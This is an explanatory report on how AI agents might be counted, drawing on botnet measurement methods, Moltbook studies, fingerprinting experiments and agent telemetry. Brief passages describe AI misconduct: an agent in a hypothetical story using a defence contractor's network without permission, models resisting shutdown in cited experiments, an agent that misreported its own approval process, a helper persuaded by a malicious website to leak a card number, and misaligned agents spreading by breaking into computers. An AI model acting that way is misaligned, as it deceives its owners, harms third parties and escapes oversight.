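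Gaps in the crawl should hardly affect the number of accounts. From June onwards the crawler found only about 85% of new posts. If it missed posts at random, the chance of it missing all three posts of an account that wrote three times would be 0.15³, or 0.3%. By the end, only a few dozen new accounts a day were starting to write, so there were few to miss.

Comments would be a much worse measure of the number of agents. De Marzo and colleagues found that a small number of spam accounts had flooded 33,578 posts with repetitive comments. These posts were only 0.8% of the total but contained about 10 million comments, half of all those collected. The researchers excluded the flooded posts before calculating the weekly figures.

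An earlier archive shows how a slow start to data collection can look like growth. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses nine days of data with 27,269 agents and reports that the platform grew from 149 agents on 30 January to over 27,000 on 5 February. But the site's own counter already stood at 32,912 on 30 January, so at least part of the reported growth must reflect how fast the archive discovered accounts. The paper also describes 10,037 agents within 24 hours as peak "concurrent" activity, although that is a one-day footprint.

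Zhang and colleagues also looked for accounts with a common owner. They found signs of coordination, such as numbered names, identical posts or activity at the same times, in 3,734 accounts (13.7%). One group had 141 numbered variants of the same name. The true share of accounts with a common owner could be higher, because the search would miss an owner who varies names and texts. It could also be lower, because agents with different owners may follow the same schedule and so be active at the same times.

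### A test for autonomous activity

In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate agents that ran by themselves from accounts that people operated by hand or soon abandoned. They merged a weekly crawl, a full crawl in June and another group's daily archive. All three used the platform's own identifiers for posts and comments, so the researchers could match entries exactly, without the errors that address churn causes in botnet data. The merged data contained 181,946 accounts up to 15 June.

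This total fits well with that of De Marzo and colleagues, who counted 2,963 more accounts 113 days later. That is an increase of about 26 a day, which matches the few tens of new authors a day they reported. Lai and colleagues give the number of authors as 181,585 elsewhere in their paper, but the discrepancy is too small to matter here.

They then removed accounts in four steps:

| Requirement | Accounts left |
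|---|---|
| Appears in the merged data | 181,946 |
| Last active at least 15 days after registering | 135,860 |
| At most one silence of more than seven days | 96,659 |
| At least ten posts or comments | 38,199 |
| Regular spacing between them | 30,076 |

The last step took the logarithm of each gap between an account's posts or comments and measured how far each logarithm was from their median. The median of these distances had to be at most 1. If the logarithms were natural, at least half of an account's gaps had to be between 0.37 and 2.7 times its median gap.

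This is a loose test. A person who writes by hand at 9:00, 13:00 and 18:00 every day has gaps of 4, 5 and 15 hours and a score of 0.22, which passes easily. Some agents on a strict timer would fail. An agent that posts about every four hours, comments one minute later and comments again 20 minutes after that scores about 2.5. The filter also removed 58,460 accounts that had written fewer than ten times, some of which may have been autonomous. The true number of autonomous accounts could therefore be above or below 30,076.

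Only 7,646 of the 30,076 accounts wrote in more than one calendar week. Lai and colleagues analysed 53,794 combinations of an account and a week in which it wrote, an average of about 2,700 accounts a week over 20 weeks. The 30,076 accounts are a footprint, counted after filtering, and far fewer were active at any one time.

This table puts the figures side by side:

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Type |
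|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | Registered accounts | Launch to about 1 February | Footprint |
| 17,000 | Owners in the database | Launch to about 1 February | Footprint |
| 184,909 | Accounts that wrote something | 27 January to 6 October | Footprint |
| 124,000 | Accounts that wrote something | Busiest week | Footprint for one week |
| 181,946 | Accounts in the merged data | 27 January to 15 June | Footprint |
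| 30,076 | Accounts that passed the test | 27 January to 15 June | Filtered footprint |

None of them is a live population, though the weekly figure comes closest.

Regular posting is also weak evidence of whether owners supervise their agents. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and concluded that most owners were running their agents interactively. The same pattern would appear if agents ran unattended on laptops that people switch off at night, much as the number of Torpig bots online rose and fell with the time of day where their victims lived. De Marzo and colleagues, by contrast, think there was too much activity for people to have directed each post.

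Asking the agents how they operate would not give a reliable answer. Lai and colleagues had six owners question their agents. One agent said it could not post replies without its owner's approval, but the owner reported that there was no approval step and that the agent posted automatically every three hours.

Owners are easier to identify for accounts that wrote something. Of these 181,946 accounts, 97% displayed the X name of the person who had claimed them. Lai and colleagues looked up the X names behind 1,494 long-running accounts and seem to have found a different name for each, so the ratio of 88 accounts per owner probably does not apply to agents that people kept running. But 213 of those X accounts had been suspended or no longer existed under that name, so even a claimed agent may be hard to trace to a person.

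### What one agent is

Even if every Moltbook account belonged to an AI system, one account might not be one agent. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, OpenClaw wakes an agent about every 30 minutes and gives the model text files that describe its character, tools and memories. The owner thinks of this as one assistant, but it is about 48 separate model runs a day that share these files.

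Counting models would give only a few agents in the world, because thousands of assistants use the same model. If each running process counted as an agent, an assistant would become a new one every time it woke up. Counting persistent memories treats the assistant as one agent, even if its owner switches to another company's model. But if the owner copies the memory folder and starts both copies, there are two agents with the same past. Accounts are the easiest unit to count, but an owner can open as many as a website allows.

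In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose counting bundles of goals instead. Their article opens with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets an assistant called Claude 6.1-Agent speed up their home internet. It starts seventeen copies of itself, consults agents built on another company's model and sends out small open-source agents to examine the router. Together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Three months later the small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of Claude that approved the connection. The Claudes could be counted as one agent, because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

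The answer matters to Arbel and colleagues because they want the law to be able to deter agents. They distinguish "thin" identity, which links an agent's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which separates agents from each other. Wiz counted by thin identity when it found 17,000 owners. Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough, because an owner often cannot predict or monitor what an agent does. Employers have a similar problem with employees, so the law also punishes employees for their own crimes.

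To show why goals should mark the boundary between agents, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either does something wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if neither minds which of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

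Copies of a model could resemble either pair. They belong to one agent if each copy's goal is to have the user's problem solved by any copy, and they are separate agents if each copy's goal is to solve the problem itself. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy of them existed. They take this to suggest that at least some models treat their copies as an extension of themselves. The evidence is weak because the prompt also told the model that it would never run again, which alone may have caused the difference.

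Arbel and colleagues' definition suits their legal purpose but is very hard to use for a census. As they acknowledge, nobody can read an agent's goals from its model, and two agents may behave alike while pursuing different goals. An agent may also change gradually as its owner replaces its model, instructions and memories, with no clear point at which a new agent begins.

Arbel and colleagues' solution is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which a human owns and AI agents run. It could hold property and be sued, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate. Agents in charge of an A-corp would want to protect its money, so they would delegate power only to agents that share their goals, and badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. Over time, each surviving A-corp should therefore behave like one agent. A public registry would make A-corps easy to count, but an A-corp could contain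 one agent or thousands. The registry would also miss anyone who did not register, and Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to be enough.

### A definition from ecology

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use a definition that depends less on agents' goals. They study when a population of misaligned agents, meaning agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend, could grow by breaking into computers and starting more agents. They count active AI systems, each with its model, tools, memory and computing budget, rather than machines, processes or requests to a model. A controller and its internal helpers count as one unit when they act as one system. Restarting a system or copying its model adds to the population only if it results in another active system that can help the population grow.

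They based this partly on botnet research that distinguishes an infected machine from one that is actually connected to the botnet. The choice of unit affects what their model predicts. With N units, the population changes according to:

τ × dN/dt = N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

Here τ is the duration of one joint attempt to add units, and p(N) is the chance that it succeeds. After a success, each existing unit adds κ new ones on average, and the population loses a share μ of its units during each attempt. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, the population grows once p(N) exceeds 20%. Suppose it takes 1,000 cooperating units to reach this chance. If each unit consists of a controller and ten helpers, counting every controller and helper would put the same threshold at 11,000.

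The paper calls its model a toy theory. Its definition of a unit requires that the unit can help the population grow, but most assistants never try to start other agents, so a general census would have to drop that condition.

### An owner whose agent starts ten helpers

Suppose an owner asks an assistant to plan a trip. The assistant starts ten helpers, each of which searches one hotel website for five minutes, reports back and ends. The assistant does this five times during the day.

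| Unit | Most at one time | Over the day |
|---|---|---|
| Running agents, including helpers | 11 | 51 |
| Persistent memories | 1 | 1 |
| Bundles of goals (Arbel and colleagues) | 1 | 1 |
| Active systems (Crawley and Tanaka) | 1 | 1 |
| Owners | 1 | 1 |

Both definitions count the assistant and its helpers as one agent, one because they share a goal and the other because they act as one system. If a million owners did the same, counting each helper as an agent would give 51 million agents a day, while either definition would give a million.

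The definitions give different counts when something goes wrong. Suppose the assistant crashes and one helper keeps searching for hotels on its own for weeks. The helper still has the original goal, so by Arbel and colleagues' test there is arguably still only one agent. But it no longer acts as part of the assistant's system, so under Crawley and Tanaka's definition it is a separate unit. Now suppose a malicious website persuades a helper to send the owner's card number to a stranger while it continues to deliver hotel prices. Judged by goals, the helper has become a second agent. But the system still appears to work as one, so under Crawley and Tanaka's definition the count would probably stay at one.

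Crawley and Tanaka's rule is more practical for counting loosely supervised agents, because a log can show when a helper started, whom it reported to and when it stopped. It seems sensible to count an assistant and its helpers as one agent and to publish the number of helpers separately. A helper that outlives its assistant should then count as a separate agent, because nobody is watching it.

The rule is still vague for large groups. Crawley and Tanaka mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous math problem. These could count as one unit if a single controller directed them all, or as 10,000 if they worked independently and shared their discoveries.

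### Counts from an operator's own logs

A company that runs agents on its own computers avoids most of the problems outsiders face in counting agents on Moltbook. It can record each start and stop instead of inferring activity from posts, and address churn and NAT do not affect its count. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, said that about 30,000 agents were running at once on an internal platform.

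Moltbook's operator also had complete logs of its accounts, but strangers created those accounts and could claim to be anything. A company that starts the agents itself knows that they are agents, but outsiders cannot check its count, which covers only its own platform.

The figure also depends on how the company counts helpers. If the 30,000 included ten helpers for every main agent, it would include only about 2,700 main agents. If each agent ran for an hour on average and the live population stayed constant, the footprint for a day would be 30,000 × (1 + 24/1), or 750,000 agents.

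Anthropic's figure is not comparable to the 30,076 Moltbook accounts that passed Lai and colleagues' test, although the two numbers are almost the same. Anthropic's agents were all running at the same time, whereas the Moltbook accounts accumulated over 20 weeks, and only about 2,700 of them wrote anything in an average week.

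## How AI agent traffic differs from bot traffic

Anthropic could count the agents on its platform from its own logs, but anyone counting agents across many platforms has to rely mainly on the traffic that agents send to websites and other services. This traffic lacks most of the regular patterns that let researchers recognise Torpig or Conficker bots.

### One program or many

Bots of one family run nearly the same code. Every Torpig bot contacted its command server in the same format, so a single valid report showed that the sender belonged to the botnet. AI agents share no such format. An owner chooses a framework, the software that runs the agent's tools and stores its files, and usually a model too. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, notes that OpenClaw works with any language model, which can run on the owner's computer or a provider's hardware.

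| | Bots of one family | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Software | One program in a few versions | Many frameworks and models |
| Rendezvous point | Command server or peer-to-peer network | None that all agents share |
| Timing | Fixed reporting schedule | Mostly set by the task |
| Destinations | Operator's servers, other bots, victims | Mostly ordinary websites and services |
| Location | Infected computers and devices | Owners' computers, rented servers, providers' clouds |

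Model services are the closest thing AI agents have to a shared rendezvous point. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. OpenClaw's heartbeat makes an agent call its model on a schedule. But a website cannot see these calls, and an agent with a local model does not send them over the internet.

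A website can count only its own visitors, and most AI traffic does not come from agents in the sense used here. DataDome, a company that filters automated traffic, recorded nearly 25 billion requests from "AI agents" between July and September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). Two Meta crawlers, which fetch pages automatically, sent 12.4 billion of them. Agents that operate a web browser sent 58.2 million requests in September, about 0.7% of average monthly AI traffic that quarter.

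That was nearly five times the August figure, partly because Meta had released a personal agent called Muse. HUMAN Security, another company that monitors automated traffic, reported an even steeper rise, according to Fortune (2026). Requests from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold. The increase is so large mainly because there was so little of this traffic a year earlier.

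Request counts are also a poor measure of the number of agents. Muse sent 29.1 million requests to DataDome's customers in its first 12 days. That would be 291,000 tasks if a typical task took 100 requests, but only 29,100 if it took 1,000, and neither figure would show how many agents carried out the tasks.

### Where agents' addresses come from

Botnet researchers could usually assume that a bot's IP address matched the infected machine's location, but this is often untrue of agents. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix et al., 2026) sent six agents to its own test websites and looked up the IP addresses the visits came from.

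Agents running on the researchers' own computers used those computers' normal internet connections. Traffic from ChatGPT Agent, which runs in OpenAI's cloud, always came from one autonomous system (AS), which belongs to the web infrastructure company Cloudflare. Traffic from the cloud version of Browser Use came from 35 ASes and Skyvern's came from 34, and almost none of their addresses belonged to data centres. Fayolle and colleagues attribute this to residential proxies, which relay traffic through home connections.

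| Source of the address | Examples | Effect on an address count |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's home or office line | OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome | Address churn raises it, NAT lowers it |
| Server rented by the owner | Any self-hosted agent | Accurate for one agent with a fixed address; lower if several agents share a server |
| Provider's shared exit addresses | ChatGPT Agent | Sharing lowers it |
| Residential proxies | Browser Use's cloud, Skyvern | Changing proxies raises it |

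Suppose 1,000 agents share ten exit addresses, and another 1,000 use proxies that give each agent a new address for each of 20 tasks. Counting addresses would give a total of ten agents for the first group and up to 20,000 for the second. CARDCount could not correct the second figure, because the proxy service, not an internet provider, controls when an agent's address changes.

Proxies also route agents' traffic through the home connections of unrelated households. A website that treats visitors from home connections as people would miss these agents. Treating every data-centre address as automated would catch most of Muse's traffic, since 99.3% of a sample of its requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks. Each Muse agent has its own virtual machine, but Help Net Security does not report whether each machine also has its own public address, so there could be far fewer addresses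 than agents.

### Two fingerprinting experiments

Websites can also look for traces of the visitor's software and behaviour, a method called fingerprinting. Before a page loads, the browser starts an encrypted connection, using a protocol called TLS, by sending a list of the encryption methods it supports. Different programs send different lists. Once the page loads, its JavaScript can read properties such as the screen size and the number of processor cores, or record mouse movements and keystrokes.

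Fayolle and colleagues tested OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern in January and February 2026. For comparison, they also visited the test sites by hand and with ordinary scraping and browser-automation programs. The final dataset had 1,383 visits. They left out the simplest scrapers, trained a classifier on 80% of the remaining visits, and tested how often it identified the right tool for the other 20%.

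*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The researchers sent AutoGen, Browser Use, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern through seven test pages 30 times each. Each page had a small task, such as finding a button that appeared only when the mouse was over a panel. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three traditional crawlers also visited the site 30 times each. The researchers repeatedly trained a classifier on 29 runs of each kind of visitor and tested it on the remaining run of each.

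| Signals used | Accuracy, Lille | Accuracy, Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and network | 59.6% | not tested |
| Timing of requests | not tested | 85.7% |
| TLS connection | 45.4% | 76.7% |
| HTTP headers | tested with browser properties | 82.0% |
| Browser properties | 93.1% | not tested |
| Mouse, keyboard and page behaviour | not tested | 100% |
| All signals together | 99.3% | 100% |

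The last two Massachusetts figures leave out the crawlers, which did not run the JavaScript that recorded behaviour.

TLS fingerprinting worked badly in the Lille study because agents on a person's computer often use the same version of Chrome as the person. Browser properties identified agents much better. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, while Skyvern reported 32 cores. Features meant to hide an agent sometimes exposed it. Crawl4AI sent a false browser version in its request headers, but a JavaScript function still returned the true one.

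The Massachusetts experiment found clear differences in how agents use a page. Skyvern filled in text fields without any keystrokes. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT typed each character and moved the mouse from one click to the next. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button.

### Would the fingerprints work on real traffic?

Neither group measured its classifier's accuracy on visitors from outside its own experiment. Fayolle and colleagues also recorded four months of uninvited traffic, but they calculated accuracy only from visits they started themselves. Both groups compared agents with crawlers or automation programs, so their results do not show how well these signals separate agents from malware.

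The human visitors were not very varied either. In Lille, they were the researchers themselves, using two Linux computers. In Massachusetts, all 30 participants seem to have used a laptop belonging to the researchers, who wanted to keep the participants' own addresses out of the logs. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise a few particular machines instead of people in general. Kang and colleagues tested for this by removing features that might identify the source machine. Accuracy with all signals combined stayed at 100%, because behaviour alone was enough to reach that.

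But the agents' behaviour depended on the test site. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last of the seven pages in every run, and the classifier's inputs included which pages a visitor had opened. That clue would not be available on an online shop. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may differ on other sites and may fall as agents change, and they did not test later versions. In Lille, several tools changed noticeably within four months.

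The two experiments also produced different results for ChatGPT. Its TLS fingerprint alone identified it perfectly in Lille, but TLS and HTTP signals hardly separated it from Claude and Gemini in Massachusetts. Kang and colleagues suggest that these three agents may share infrastructure. A simpler explanation is that the researchers ran the three companies' models in the same kind of browser on their own system. They list no unusual headers for ChatGPT, whereas the ChatGPT Agent that visited the Lille sites from OpenAI's cloud sent two headers that identified it. If this explanation is right, a fingerprint for ChatGPT's cloud agent would miss agents that use OpenAI's models in other software.

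Even a very accurate classifier can produce a bad count when agents are rare. Suppose a website receives a million visits from people and 10,000 from agents. A classifier that finds every agent but mislabels 1% of the human visits as agents would count 20,000 agent visits, twice the true number. The Massachusetts result does not rule out a 1% error rate, because with no mistakes in only 30 human sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

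### Two copies of the same agent

Fingerprinting identifies an agent's type, so it cannot normally distinguish two copies of the same agent. Kang and colleagues note that their method would put two agents with the same underlying system and decision-making process in one class. If 1,000 customers use ChatGPT's cloud agent, a website may record the same screen size, number of processor cores and TLS fingerprint 1,000 times. Because every copy shares these properties, they make the type easy to recognise but are useless for counting copies. Torpig's identifier, by contrast, differed between nearly all machines, so it could be used to count them.

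Some agents' fingerprints vary, but not in a way that helps to count the agents. Browser Use's cloud reported from 2 to 64 processor cores, so one customer's agent could look like several. An agent running in its owner's browser has that browser's fingerprint, which may distinguish it from other owners' agents but not from the owner browsing by hand or a second agent in the same browser.

Cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser, can be better identifiers. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern and OpenClaw kept cookies from one session to the next, so a website could recognise them when they returned. Crawl4AI and Browser Use started each session without cookies unless the user changed the settings, so a website that counted cookies would count each session as a new agent. Claude for Chrome can use the cookies already in its user's browser, so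 a website might count the agent and its user as one visitor.

### Declared names

An operator can also declare that a visitor is an AI agent, traditionally in the User-Agent line. F-Secure used the same line to tell Conficker machines apart. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each use separate names for the programs that collect training data, index pages for AI search and fetch pages when a user asks a question.

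These names identify crawlers much better than agents that use an ordinary browser. PPC Land writes that Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas present themselves as browsers, and that Claude's extension appears as Chrome. Srinivasan (2026) explains in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* that Amazon objects to this practice in its dispute with Perplexity. She also notes that websites cannot verify a User-Agent line, since any program can send the same line as Chrome or Google's crawler.

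Staufer and colleagues searched public documents up to the end of 2025 for each developer's policy on identification. Only seven of the 30 agents had stable User-Agent names and published IP address ranges that a website could check. Six explicitly used Chrome-like User-Agent names together with home or local IP addresses. For 21 agents, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI.

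These figures are counts of products, not traffic, and are based on the products' documentation. The researchers did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their developers document. The seven identifiable products could account for most agent traffic or very little.

### Signed requests

A newer system, Web Bot Auth, makes a declared identity hard to forge ("bot" here means any automated program). According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), the operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a fixed location on its own domain. Its software signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

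*HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (Internet Engineering Task Force [IETF], 2026), an earlier draft of the specification, requires the signature to cover the destination and include a creation time, an expiry time and a key identifier. Someone who copied a signed request could therefore not reuse its signature on another website or after the signature expired. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). The IETF, which develops internet standards, has not yet approved it as a standard.

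ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the 2025 index that signed its requests. According to the security company CHEQ, Shopify announced signing in May 2026, Google began signing requests from its crawlers in June, and Amazon has added support for signing to its browser service for agents. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta started signing some Muse requests around 12 October, but that few carried a signature by the end of the month.

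Websites also need software that checks the signatures. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* explains how Akamai checks them on its own network before a request reaches a customer's site. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists Cloudflare and Vercel as also checking signatures, but calls the system "still niche on the open web". None of these sources gives the share of agent requests that are signed.

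A signature identifies the service that sent the request, so it has the same weakness as a fingerprint for counting agents. A service can sign the requests of a million agents with one key. It could in principle give each agent its own key, but websites could then track each customer's agent from site to site.

A valid signature also does not prove that a language model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity, just as people with scripts could open "agent" accounts on Moltbook. Agents that don't sign their traffic are probably a larger problem. *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth do not work for agents that never identify themselves. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a laptop has little reason to publish a key, so a count of signed traffic would mostly cover agents from large services.

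### Whether traffic can show supervision

A website operator who could recognise every agent would still not know which ones were loosely supervised. Owners approve an agent's actions in a chat window or on their own computer, and the website receives only the request that follows. The operator can at most look for indirect signs in the timing of requests.

One possible sign is a pause before an important step. Staufer and colleagues found four agents that asked for approval only at high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. Most of a visit by such an agent would contain no approval pauses, even with an attentive owner. In DataDome's sample, 8.9% of Muse's requests went to sensitive pages, mostly forms, so a website would have few chances to observe such a pause. Five agents in the index offered a mode in which the owner watches the agent work, and watching alone causes no pause.

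An agent's traffic can also pause for reasons other than human approval. In the Massachusetts experiment, seven of ChatGPT's 30 runs took about 700 seconds, with long gaps between bursts of requests. Kang and colleagues thought the agent was probably waiting, either for confirmation or for the model to finish reasoning. AutoGen was also slow, apparently because it called its model before every action. A two-second approval would not stand out among delays like these.

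Round-the-clock activity is another possible sign that an agent is running unattended, since nobody can watch one continuously for days. But to detect it, an observer has to recognise the same agent all day, which fingerprints and signatures do not allow. Combined traffic from many agents is little help. Muse's traffic rose and fell with its users' daily activity, which suggests that people started the tasks during the day, but they may have closed the window right afterwards. The daytime peak on Moltbook was ambiguous for a similar reason.

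Lewis studied the first twelve days of Moltbook, using a dataset with sub-second timestamps, and identified three agents with machine signatures that she says rule out a person operating them by hand. The signatures are evidence that software produced the posts, but they do not show whether an owner approved the posts in advance or read them afterwards.

An agent's type may be a better clue than its timing to whether a person is involved. According to Staufer and colleagues, Comet and Browser Use gave users no way to step in during a task, while ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before a purchase. Six business products could run agents that started when an e-mail arrived or a database changed and then worked without human involvement. Settings also matter, since agents built with HubSpot's Breeze needed approval for their actions by default but could work without it when triggered by an event.

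Neither fingerprinting experiment compared supervised runs with unsupervised ones, so neither tested these signs. Researchers could do so by giving the same agent the same tasks with approval steps switched on and off. The results might support an estimate for a large group even if they could not classify any single agent. Let s be the share of supervised runs that contain a long pause, f the share of unsupervised runs that contain one, and p the share observed on a real website. Then:

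share of supervised runs = (p − f) ÷ (s − f)

If s is 80%, f is 30% and p is 40%, an estimated 20% of the runs were supervised. If f is really 20%, the same p gives an estimate of 33%. The value of f depends on how long a model takes to respond, so researchers would have to measure it again whenever a new model came into use.

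## Which botnet methods could count loosely supervised AI agents

Botnet methods estimate the size of a population but don't measure how closely anyone supervises its members. They could give at most a total count of AI agents, and researchers would need other evidence to estimate the share that is loosely supervised. Each method also relies on something that bots happened to have in common, such as contacting the same server.

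| Method | What it needs | Do agents supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sinkhole | A server that all members contact | Partly, since some frameworks have an update server |
| Address correction | Addresses that each belong to one host for a known time | Mostly on home connections |
| Crawling | Members that list other members | Rarely |
| DNS probing | A domain name that only members look up | Almost, for some update servers |
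| Capture-recapture | Two lists on which the same member is recognisable | Rarely |

### Update servers

The nearest equivalent of a sinkhole is an update server, which a program contacts to check for a newer version. It belongs to the program's developers, so nobody has to take over a domain name. OpenClaw's *Usage telemetry and update checks* explains that each installation contacts the project's server once a day unless the owner has turned this off. The request contains the OpenClaw version, some technical details of the computer, and whether it came from a typed command or from the "gateway", the part of OpenClaw that runs continuously.

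The request contains no identifier, so the developers cannot tell whether an installation also contacted them the day before. They can still count installations for a single day, because each one stores the last successful reply for 24 hours and sends another request only after that. If 50,000 requests arrive in a day, about 50,000 installations were probably running at some point that day. Address churn and NAT do not distort this figure, because the developers are counting requests, not addresses.

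The count would still miss some installations and include others more than once. Owners can switch the check off or point it at their own server. An installation that loses its stored data at every restart would send the request again each time. Anyone could also inflate the total with a script that sends the same request, much as somebody inflated the BlackWorm counter.

A weekly total is harder to get, because adding seven daily counts would count an installation that is always running seven times. OpenClaw had designed a solution that needs no identifier but had not yet switched it on. After the daily check, an installation would send a second message containing only the date and a "gap" from 1 to 31, apparently the number of days since its last such message. The server would store only the number of messages for each date and gap.

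Suppose 1,000 messages arrive on Monday and 1,000 on Tuesday, and 900 of Tuesday's have a gap of 1. Those 900 installations also reported on Monday, so there were 1,100 different installations over the two days. For a longer period, the analyst numbers the days from 1 and counts a message on day k only if its gap is at least k:

installations = sum over all days k of (messages on day k with a gap of k or more)

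Each installation then counts once, on the first day it reports. This works for periods of up to 31 days if new installations send the largest gap.

Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, already counts its installations in a similar way. Its developers first tried counting IP addresses. According to LWN, one day's 3 million update checks included up to 2,000 from a single address, probably from an office with 1,000 to 2,000 machines behind NAT. The developers could not determine the number of installations even to within a factor of two to four. Fedora's *DNF Better Counting* proposed that each machine mark one request every seven days so the project could count the marked requests.

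The mark also shows roughly how old the installation is. Fedora's *mirrors countme* lists four age groups, from one week to more than six months, which help separate lasting installations from test machines that exist for a few hours. Age would also help in counting AI agents, since a company that starts a fresh copy of an agent for every task would otherwise seem to have thousands of agents.

A permanent identifier would make counting easier still. DenchClaw, a variant of OpenClaw, creates a random identifier when it first runs and keeps it through restarts and upgrades. This would work much like Torpig's machine identifier, except that copying the whole folder would give two installations the same identifier. But the identifier also lets DenchClaw's developers follow one installation for months, which OpenClaw's developers chose not to do.

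OpenClaw's analytics database does not store IP addresses either, although it keeps each request's approximate location for three months. Since IP addresses commonly count as personal data in the European Union, a project that doesn't keep them has less to justify. But without them, nobody can later check the daily count against the number of addresses.

### Tool registries and model services

Agents also contact registries, sites from which they or their owners download tools. ClawHub, the site for sharing OpenClaw skills, counts the users who install each skill. OpenClaw's *Telemetry* says that ClawHub records an installation only if the user is logged in and has not disabled reporting. Removing a skill does not lower the count, so even the figure for current installations is closer to a footprint than to a live population. Because ClawHub counts users, someone with ten agents counts once.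 An earlier version of ClawHub's *Telemetry* describes a scrambled identifier for the folder that contained the skills. This identifier could have distinguished some installations with the same owner, but ClawHub no longer collects it.

Other registries publish download figures. *How are AI Agents used?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. It reports that the number of public MCP tools rose from about 5,000 to 177,000 in a year, while downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. The figures show fast growth in use, but one agent may need ten tools, and an automated system may download the same tool every time it starts. AISI also notes that one of its main sources, the Python Package Index, has a mostly Western user base.

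The companies that run language models can observe many more agents. An agent that uses a hosted model must contact the model service repeatedly, and the service can link each request to a customer's account or access key. Since most widely used agents rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, these three companies could probably observe a large share of all agents, including many on internal company systems that outsiders cannot reach.

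An access key identifies the paying customer, who may use it for a single assistant or 10,000 agents. A chatbot and an agent may use the same model through the same key, so the company providing the model would have to identify agents from their requests, for example by looking for repeated tool calls. That would mean analysing customers' confidential traffic for a purpose they may not have agreed to. Outside researchers have no access to this traffic and would depend on totals the company chose to publish.

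Adding several companies' totals would also count some agents more than once. An agent may switch between a local and a hosted model, as Lewis notes, or use one company's model for difficult tasks and another's for routine ones. Agents that run only on local models would not be counted at all.

### Domains of abandoned tools

An outsider can sometimes set up an observation point without anyone's help. If a tool's developer stops paying for its domain name, the outsider can register it, and agents that still have the tool will contact the outsider's server. The Santa Barbara group obtained Torpig's traffic in much the same way.

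Such a server might record an unusually high share of loosely supervised agents, because an agent that keeps calling a tool for months after it stopped working probably has nobody reading its error messages. But it would miss agents that don't use that tool, and it might also record ordinary programs, search crawlers and security scanners that contact the same domain name.

Collecting agents' requests at an abandoned tool's server is harder to justify, legally and ethically, than running Torpig's sinkhole was. The lawyer's argument that the sinkhole might not be a wiretap could also apply to the tool's server. But Torpig's bots would otherwise have sent their data to criminals, and the researchers used it to warn the victims. An agent's owner has usually suffered no crime, and the agent's requests may contain access keys or private documents.

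Data protection law would also apply to what the researcher keeps. Counting requires only the time of each request, the tool's version and perhaps the network the request came from, so the server could discard everything else on arrival. The rules differ between countries, and a researcher would need legal advice and an ethics review before registering the name, not afterwards as in the Torpig case.

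Replies to an agent also need care, because any text in them may become part of the language model's input. The Santa Barbara group knew that its acknowledgement would not change the malware's behaviour, but a notice that the tool is no longer maintained could lead an agent to look for a replacement and install it. A bare error code would be safer, although it too could cause the agent to try something else.

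### Where address correction would work

Böck and colleagues' CARDCount method would suit agents that run all day on home computers, because RIPE Atlas probes supply the data it needs on how long home connections keep an address. Some providers reassign addresses at very regular intervals. Telefónica in Spain, for example, reassigned about 90% of its addresses after exactly 24 hours.

Many OpenClaw installations run on rented servers instead, where the home probes provide no data. If an owner keeps a server for months, its address rarely changes, so the count needs almost no correction. CARDCount would greatly undercount servers rented for only a day or so, as it does machines that are infected only briefly. A plain count of addresses therefore usually works better for servers.

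The method is of little use for agents behind shared exit addresses or residential proxies, as the last section explained. An analyst should first remove those addresses and report their number, because a correction based on home connections would produce a precise but meaningless total for the agents behind them.

### Why crawling has little to work with

Storm and Hajime bots had to pass on each other's addresses because they had no central server. An AI agent can usually do its work with just a model, some tools and its owner, so it doesn't need other agents' addresses.

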